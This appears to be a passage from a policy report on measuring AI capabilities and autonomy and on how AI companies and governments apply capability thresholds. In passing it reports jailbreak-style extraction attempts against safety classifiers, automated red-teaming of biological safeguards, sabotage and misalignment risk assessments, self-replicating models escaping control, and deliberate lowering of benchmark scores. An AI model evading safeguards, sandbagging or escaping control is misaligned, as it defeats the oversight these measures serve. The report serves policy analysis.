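A companion study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), develops a test for the Act's upper category. Evaluators would run a model on up to six existing benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and machine learning. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces many related scores with a few combined ones, would set each benchmark's weight. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reached that of a reference model. The study uses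 GPT-4o as an example but leaves the choice of reference model to the authority that enforces the Act.

A model that did badly on one benchmark could skip the rest, which would save work. The study also lists ways to stop companies from deliberately lowering their models' scores, and recommends updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months.

The method suits the Act's definition quite well, because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones and does not mention particular dangers. For the same reason, a combined score is a poor guide to those dangers. If four benchmarks have equal weights, a model that scores 90 in mathematics, 90 in programming, 60 in general knowledge and 40 in science has the same average as one that scores 70 in all four. Both would be classified the same way, although the second is probably more useful to someone trying to make a toxin.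 Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding benchmarks would not help assess biological capabilities, and they did not examine whether their method is suitable for deciding which models have systemic risk.

The proposal depends on the six-month updates. If the authority had chosen GPT-4o in 2025 and never replaced it, the test would by now cover many models that are far from the most advanced.

### The same model under different test conditions

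A capability score also depends on the tools evaluators give the model. Burden and colleagues point out that web search or a calculator can let a model do things it could not do alone. They want evaluators to specify these tools in advance and give every model the same ones.

Desai and colleagues excluded four of their benchmarks because the results depended on how they asked the questions. They compared their rankings of three models with those from HELM, an earlier study, and the correlation averaged 0.25 on these four benchmarks and 0.74 on ten others. The correlation was probably lower on the four because HELM first showed worked examples to the models, though three models are too few for a precise comparison.

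The setup could also matter a great deal for interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzles, similar to video games, in which players must discover the rules by trial and error, without instructions. In a hypothetical case, one company's model scores 95% with a setup adapted for it and 70% with the standard one, while a competitor's scores 80% with the standard one.

A rule covering every model that scores above 90% would apply to the first model on one setup but not on the other. The ranking would also be uncertain. Someone who quoted only the 95% and 80% scores would conclude that the first model was better at these puzzles, even though it had a setup made for it and the second model had a general one.

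Which of the first model's scores is more useful depends on the purpose. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, because every model is tested under the same conditions. But a regulator worried about misuse needs to know what a determined user could get out of the model, and such a user would build the best setup available. The adapted setup is therefore better for safety thresholds, unless somebody finds one that gets even more out of the model. A law that sets a capability threshold without specifying the tools, the number of attempts and the permitted cost lets whoever runs the test decide much of what the threshold means.

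### Autonomy as a role

The two main ways researchers measure autonomy concern different properties. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, bases its levels on what the user does.

| Level | The user's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It acts when the user directs it |
| 2 | Collaborator | It plans and works with the user, who can take over at any point |
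| 3 | Consultant | It leads the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | It involves the user only when it is stuck, the risk is high or it needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | It does everything itself, while the user can read its logs and switch it off |

An inspector could determine an agent's level largely by reading its design, without any benchmark. Such scales also have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels to sort companies' own agents by risk. It traces the levels back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and also mentions the levels of driving automation, which regulators and carmakers already use.

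The role names can mislead anyone who compares scales, however. *Defining AI Agents* also lists a scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) that describes the AI's role instead of the user's. "Consultant" is level 2 on that scale and means that the AI helps when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it is level 3 and means almost the opposite, because the agent is in charge and consults the person. A contract or regulation that required "no more than consultant-level autonomy" would need to specify the scale.

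A more serious problem is that an agent may not be used as designed. Feng and colleagues ask how developers of level 4 agents can prevent "meaningless approvals". If a user approves every request after two seconds, an agent designed for level 4 is operating close to level 5. Usage records, such as how long people take to approve a request and how often they refuse one, would reveal the difference, and a regulator could require companies to keep them.

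Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, separate the freedom to choose a goal from the freedom to choose how to reach it. In their account, current agents have only the second, since the user still sets the goal. That freedom is still a problem for regulators, who generally assume that whoever is responsible for an activity can foresee and control its risks. A bank that tells an agent to reduce late payments may not foresee that it will start threatening customers. The levels of autonomy describe how much control the bank has kept, but an agent that works alone is not necessarily dangerous. An agent that renames holiday photographs at level 5 needs less regulation than one that transfers money at level 3.

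### Autonomy as a length of task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the independent evaluator METR, introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization computes an AI agent's time horizon. Its staff use tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do timed attempts at the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR's staff fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

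In the version of the formula that METR (2026) published in March, the curve amounts to

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1, the chance of success is 80% on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. If *β* is 0.5, the horizon is still two hours, but the agent reaches 80% only on tasks of seven and a half minutes. Two agents with the same headline number can thus differ considerably in reliability.

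The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and success varies a lot between them. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator therefore can't infer from a 50% success rate that a model is unreliable at a particular dangerous task.

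Time horizons often appear in discussions of autonomy, but one of the original study's main authors explained in a January 2026 note published by METR that they represent the amount of human labour an AI can replace, not how long it can work independently. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent well under an hour.

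An agent can have a long time horizon and a low level of autonomy, or the reverse. An agent with a horizon of 20 hours would rank near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale if a company required it to ask permission before every command. A simple program that files incoming e-mail could run unsupervised for a year, although each of its tasks would take a person a few seconds. A rule meant to keep people involved should use the levels, while a rule about what an agent could do if it escaped control should use something like the time horizon.

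### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR's measure is far better documented than most benchmarks, but it has problems that would matter if it became a legal threshold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used a time supplied by an expert instead. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase in the time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. They did not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

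By early 2026 there were also few test tasks left that the leading models failed. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had required extra safeguards for models with time horizons above 24 hours, nobody could have determined whether it applied. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

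METR then added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published these results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They add in the second half of the title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Very long tasks are part of the difficulty because, as Cotra noted in March, METR more often has to guess how long they take people.

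Other important work has no answer that a program can check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a time horizon based on software tasks overstates what the models can do in research as a whole. Because the results depend on human judgement, a company could challenge them more easily than results marked by a program.

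### Whether machines understand

"Understanding" is even harder to measure, because researchers disagree about what a test would have to show. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). They cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-technology researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed.

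People who think models can understand point to the range of questions that models answer well, including many that are not in their training data. Sceptics reply that the models have learned how words go together without any experience of what the words describe, and that good scores can come from shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer discuss a case in which a language model called BERT did nearly as well as people at choosing the assumption that an argument relied on. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to many of the correct answers. When they changed the test so that these clues no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

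Mitchell and Krakauer don't take a side in the debate over whether language models understand. They suggest that the models may have a different kind of understanding from people, based on enormous amounts of statistical information rather than the compact concepts and models of cause and effect that people use. They also suggest that each kind may suit different problems.

Researchers have since looked inside models for evidence of understanding, with mixed results. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model's internal activity represented which squares were occupied, and altering this representation changed the moves it predicted, so the model had learned more than which moves tend to follow each other. But Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on taxi journeys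 in New York and found that it gave nearly perfect directions without having learned a coherent street map. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%.

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared how well language models explain concepts with how well they use them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme would rarely make that mistake, which is why a short exam works reasonably well for people. The result shows that an exam designed for people can be misleading when a machine takes it, though it doesn't show that later models have the same weakness.

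None of the rules discussed so far requires anyone to settle this dispute. South Korea's law mentions "understanding of language" only to identify the technology it covers. The EU's duties to understand AI systems fall on the people who operate them. Rules about harm to people depend on what a system does. A law that protected AI systems for their own sake might depend on whether they have experiences, which test scores could not establish.

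These rules can therefore use observable performance in place of understanding, provided the tests go beyond familiar questions. The taxi model would have passed any test that used only ordinary journeys. A regulator assessing a medical chatbot should reword the questions, change details that ought to alter the advice, and include rare combinations of symptoms. People who disagree about whether the chatbot understands medicine can still agree that it should not recommend a drug to a patient who has just mentioned an allergy to it.

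### What people still have to choose

Measurement can make most of these terms usable in a rule, but each measure includes a choice about what is good enough or which mistakes to risk.

| Term | What evaluators can measure | What somebody still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Performance in several domains | The domains, the pass mark and whether one weak domain matters |
| Capability | Success on stated tasks with stated tools | The tools, the effort allowed and the success rate that triggers duties |
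| Autonomy as a role | When the agent must involve a person, and how carefully the person checks | Which decisions people should keep |
| Autonomy as ability | The length of task an agent can complete | The kind of task and the required reliability |
| Understanding | Performance on reworded and unfamiliar cases | Which errors are acceptable |
| Risk tier | In some cases, how often harm occurs and how serious it is | How much harm to tolerate, and who should bear it |

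Reliability illustrates the difference. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of 27 hours and *β* is 1, its 80% horizon is about 6.8 hours. Its 99% horizon would be about 16 minutes if the curve held that far. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Even a perfect measurement would not show which reliability level a law should use. An employer who wants an agent to run payroll unattended needs close to 99%, but a government worried about cyberattacks might act if an agent succeeds 5% of the time, since an attacker can keep trying.

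"Risk tier" is the concept that depends most on value judgments. Researchers might establish that a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 2% of applicants and that human recruiters wrongly reject 3%. People who accept both figures could still disagree about regulation. Some would conclude that the tool needs no special rules, while others would object if its mistakes fell mainly on disabled applicants.

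The measures that are easiest to defend scientifically also need the most frequent revision. METR has used three versions of its task collection in 20 months, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published time horizons. METR could make these changes without anyone's permission, but a legislature that wrote a particular benchmark and score into a statute would have to amend it each time. If the statute said only "high capability", the choices in the table would be left to whoever runs the tests.

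## How AI companies have applied their own capability thresholds

AI companies run many of these tests on their own models, and several also decide which results call for stronger safeguards. Like METR, they can revise their definitions without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had issued nine versions of it by July 2026. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

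### The if-then design of 2023

Anthropic's original policy applied the if-then idea to the company itself. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause if it could not have them ready in time. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was for the models of 2023, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model.

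Anthropic (2026) says it defined these two levels in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined", hoping to define them once it knew more about models at those levels. The first version also required staff to repeat the tests every three months and to design them with a safety margin of a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods.

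Anthropic revised much of this detail after a year. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2 of the policy extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to support a fixed margin.

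Version 2 also corrected the threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. This ability would originally have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic decided that safeguards this strong were unnecessary at the original level, so reaching it would now lead only to further tests and faster preparation.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, responded to version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy by lowering the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with more qualitative descriptions. Vague thresholds do make it easier for a company to argue that it hasn't crossed them, but the earlier sixfold margin also gave little protection because nobody could measure it.

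Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. Less than two months later, it applied ASL-3 for the first time, when ASL-4 was still mostly undefined.

### The ASL-3 decision

The ASL-3 threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The system card described a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus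 4 scored 63%.

This result is worrying, but it doesn't show that the model had passed the threshold, because an amateur with a good written plan for a weapon may still fail in the laboratory at a step that looks easy on paper. Anthropic said that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model.

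That was enough to justify ASL-3 because version 2 had changed the burden of proof. The company now had to show that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Suppose that danger begins at 100 and tests place a model somewhere between 70 and 110. These results don't settle whether the model needs safeguards if the rule covers only models above 100, but they are enough to require safeguards if the rule covers every model that isn't clearly below 100.

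The precaution imposed a fairly small burden. ASL-3 mainly required better security, access controls, and classifiers, which are additional AI models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers. When Anthropic's researchers tested such classifiers on an older model in January 2025, the success rate of automated attempts to extract forbidden information fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run it by about 24%. The figures for Claude Opus 4 may have been different, but Anthropic later described the cost of ASL-3 to the company as reasonable. The safeguards presumably also blocked some legitimate questions from biologists.

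Anthropic had also made the required safeguards slightly easier to meet. Eight days before the release, version 2.2 of its policy stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using one without safeguards. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, so it will find it hard to persuade outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

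Anthropic called the decision provisional, so it could remove the safeguards if later evidence showed that the model did not need them. It has not removed them, and in version 3.4 of its policy it commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections.

### Similar decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" rating for models that could, for example, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could provide such help. It used much the same reasoning in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model with a High rating in cybersecurity.

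Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. It sets an alert threshold below each level, which is supposed to give the company time to prepare.

| Model | Ability | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | Helping people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction | It could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold | Applied ASL-3 |
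| ChatGPT agent, OpenAI | Helping novices create biological threats | It had no definitive evidence either way | Applied the safeguards for High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI | Automating cyberattacks | It had no definitive evidence either way | Applied safeguards for High |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind | Assisting cyberattacks | The model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level | Tested more often and sped up work on safeguards |

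Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical level, so that disputes about whether a model has crossed a threshold happen when mistakes do less harm. If an alert comes too early, the company does some unnecessary testing. The design fails if a model passes both the alert threshold and the critical level between two rounds of tests, which becomes more likely as progress speeds up.

OpenAI avoided an argument about GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity capability by treating the model as High, but a dispute followed about its autonomy. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a High model's own misbehaviour, which the company interpreted as applying only to models that also had "long-range autonomy". Based on indirect tests, it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its framework, and therefore California's SB 53,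 which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI denied this but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but staff could not tell whether the models had passed it. Anthropic's main example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology. Its models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

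Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A nine-month study that began when Claude Opus 4 came out would have ended in February 2026, after Anthropic released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6.

A positive result is useful even if it comes late. If amateurs did much better in the laboratory with an old model, they would probably do at least as well with a new one that had no additional safeguards. A late negative result is much less useful, because the new model might provide help that the old one could not. Slow studies can therefore confirm that a company was right to add safeguards but can rarely justify removing them, which may be one reason the provisional decision of 2025 became permanent.

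The ambiguity did not stop Anthropic from protecting its own models, but the company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and the ambiguity made the policy less effective at this. If a company cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, that is enough reason to add classifiers to its own product, but apparently not enough for a government to impose costs on an entire industry.

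### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, it recommends that developers whose models could automate research protect those models against theft by hostile states, but it does not commit Anthropic to doing so if other developers do not. Anthropic's own plans at that threshold include researching better security, keeping comprehensive records of its AI development and systematically testing its models' behaviour.

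Anthropic also removed the language that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and introduced two kinds of document in its place. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals. In a Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is proceeding. Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone might let less careful developers set the pace. It also cites an estimate by the research institute RAND that the highest level of security, designed to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

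The company has since changed its thresholds again. The one for automating AI research has been particularly difficult to define.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
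| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, but clearly about progress in AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

The distinction in version 3.1 matters because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast, since they may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much compute each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

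Version 3.4 also specifies that the threshold is not met when AI tools only offset a slowdown in AI progress. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its usual rate but AI tools bring it back to normal, the tools are responsible for half of all progress, but the overall rate has not increased. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves itself. Anthropic acknowledges in its change log that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

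The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons changed in May 2026. The February version covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The threshold now covers models that can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, where the consequences could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new version requires less potential harm but more model capability, so it isn't simply stricter or weaker than the old one.

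When Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the current one.

### What replaced the tests that models outgrew

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored at or near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the tests could no longer show that the model was below a threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that the company instead relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees. According to the model's system card, none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

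Staff judgement has some value. These employees used the model on real research every day, and no benchmark reproduces that experience. But 16 is a small number. If they were a random sample, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff thinking otherwise, since

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

The survey's main weakness is that the employees could all be wrong in the same direction, which a larger survey would not fix. Their employer would have had extra duties if they had answered "yes". They also lacked a common scale, as their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic could make such surveys more informative by asking employees to predict whether the model would complete particular projects, and then checking the predictions.

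METR had the same difficulty with its own tests. In June 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. Relying on the trend is a reasonable way to estimate what a model can do, but a threshold is supposed to provide warning when the trend breaks.

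When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten working days of access and ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Outside evaluators thus came to depend more on information from the company they were evaluating.

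A model's record after release is also evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, it agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting arguments weak. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives some weight to the weeks of use without a major incident. A company can use such evidence when deciding whether to keep a model on the market, but doesn't have it when first deciding whether to release the model.

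Risk Reports are meant to combine all this evidence into one argument. The August 2026 report covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and is 186 pages long according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its central claims express probabilities in words. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that affect a model's behaviour generally) is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it has gone unnoticed. If these phrases mean 2% and 60%, the chance of having such a model and failing to stop the harm it might attempt is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%. If they mean 10% and 50%, it is 5%. Readers could therefore accept both claims and still disagree about whether the risk was low.

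### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic had to apply its definition of accelerated AI research, and informed people disagreed about the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold at the time. AP (2026), citing METR's research, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

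That figure does not settle the matter, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research, which may not have been the rate a year ago. Somebody also has to decide how much of the increase came from automation and how much from additional staff and computers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in its investigation.

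Outsiders cannot easily check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Even people who saw the evidence were uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its position to investors. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the wording changed. In one version of the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the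 day before, stated that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the prospectus is about the company's research and the system card is about a single model.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If the company has instead crossed the threshold through its expected rate of progress, the policy does not make clear whether any model counts as highly capable, and therefore whether a review is required. This ambiguity has done little harm so far because METR had already reviewed the August report.

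Crossing the threshold does not automatically require a pause either. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay its models only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, and otherwise leaves the decision to the company. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic did this even though it had already deleted its promise to pause. The pause covers general release, but much of the danger from automated research comes from models that a company uses internally.

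### Honest correction or weakened commitment

People who defend version 3 argue that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. From version 2 onwards, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The old design also discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a very expensive pause, so the company had a motive to find that it had not.

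Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came to view it more favourably. They think a company should admit what it will not do rather than leave in place a promise it would break, and they value the Risk Reports because these also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But they expect the loss of the pause commitment to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the additional openness.

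Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, lists version 3 among the company's failings because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility. SaferAI's complaint about version 2 applies more strongly to version 3, which replaced the lists of required safeguards for future levels with a call for a "strong argument".

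The timing of one change supports the critics. Under version 2.1, if a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. Two weeks later version 3 removed the threshold, leaving only the higher one. Anthropic no longer promises to produce the affirmative case, although it had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage, and the new Risk Reports cover some of the same ground.

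The defence of version 3 therefore depends heavily on whether Risk Reports are good enough to replace what that version removed. In October 2026, METR examined the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

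Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed such a critical review to appear without redactions, which counts in favour of the new approach. The conclusion is much less reassuring, because limited ability is the one protection that weakens with each new model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so auditors have no standard for checking a company's claims.

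One of Anthropic's roadmap goals was to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

Each interpretation is right about some of the changes. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 mostly corrected wording after readers and staff found cases that it handled badly, as a good regulator would. The company removed the pause commitment after finding that the old thresholds were hard to apply and that being the only company to obey them could be very costly. Nobody had found that the thresholds misdescribed the danger. In the act-or-wait model, a company's framework has a low *s*, the chance that revision fails,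 but the model assumes that revisions make the definition more accurate. When the party that pays for the safeguards also controls the definition, some revisions will reduce the cost of the safeguards instead.

### Risk tiers in the EU code of practice

The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models also lets companies set their own thresholds, which it calls systemic risk tiers, but it limits their choices. For each of four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), a provider must define tiers that

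- depend on the model's capabilities, although the provider can add other measures
- are measurable
- include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

A provider can use other criteria for additional risks it identifies if tiers would be unsuitable. It must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It must include a safety margin in case tests understated what the model can do or the model improves after testing. If the provider cannot show that the risks are acceptable, it must not simply go ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

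The third requirement is that a provider must always define the next tier before reaching it, which would have ruled out Anthropic's original approach if ASL-4 had been left completely blank. The safety margin resembles the burden of proof that led to ASL-3, because in both cases uncertainty about a model counts against releasing it. The code also requires providers to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power to do so, according to a study for the European Commission.

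However, the code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. One company could set its first biological tier at a model that can help a science graduate, and another at a model that can replace a leading specialist. Both tiers might be measurable, and both companies could write a justification. The Commission can challenge a weak justification and fine the company if necessary, but it would have to show that the company's tier was inappropriate without having published one of its own.

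Anthropic's threshold for automated research would fit these requirements awkwardly, because it depends partly on how fast the company's research is going and why, and neither is a capability of a model. The company addresses legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin objects that this document is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment, where automated AI research would take place first.

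## Government decisions on particular models without a defined test

AI companies publish their thresholds, though these are often vague. In June 2026 the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without publishing a threshold. The European Commission can apply a published law to the same two companies, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that its developer is still testing.

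### An American order with a classified definition

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" but does not define them. It gives officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

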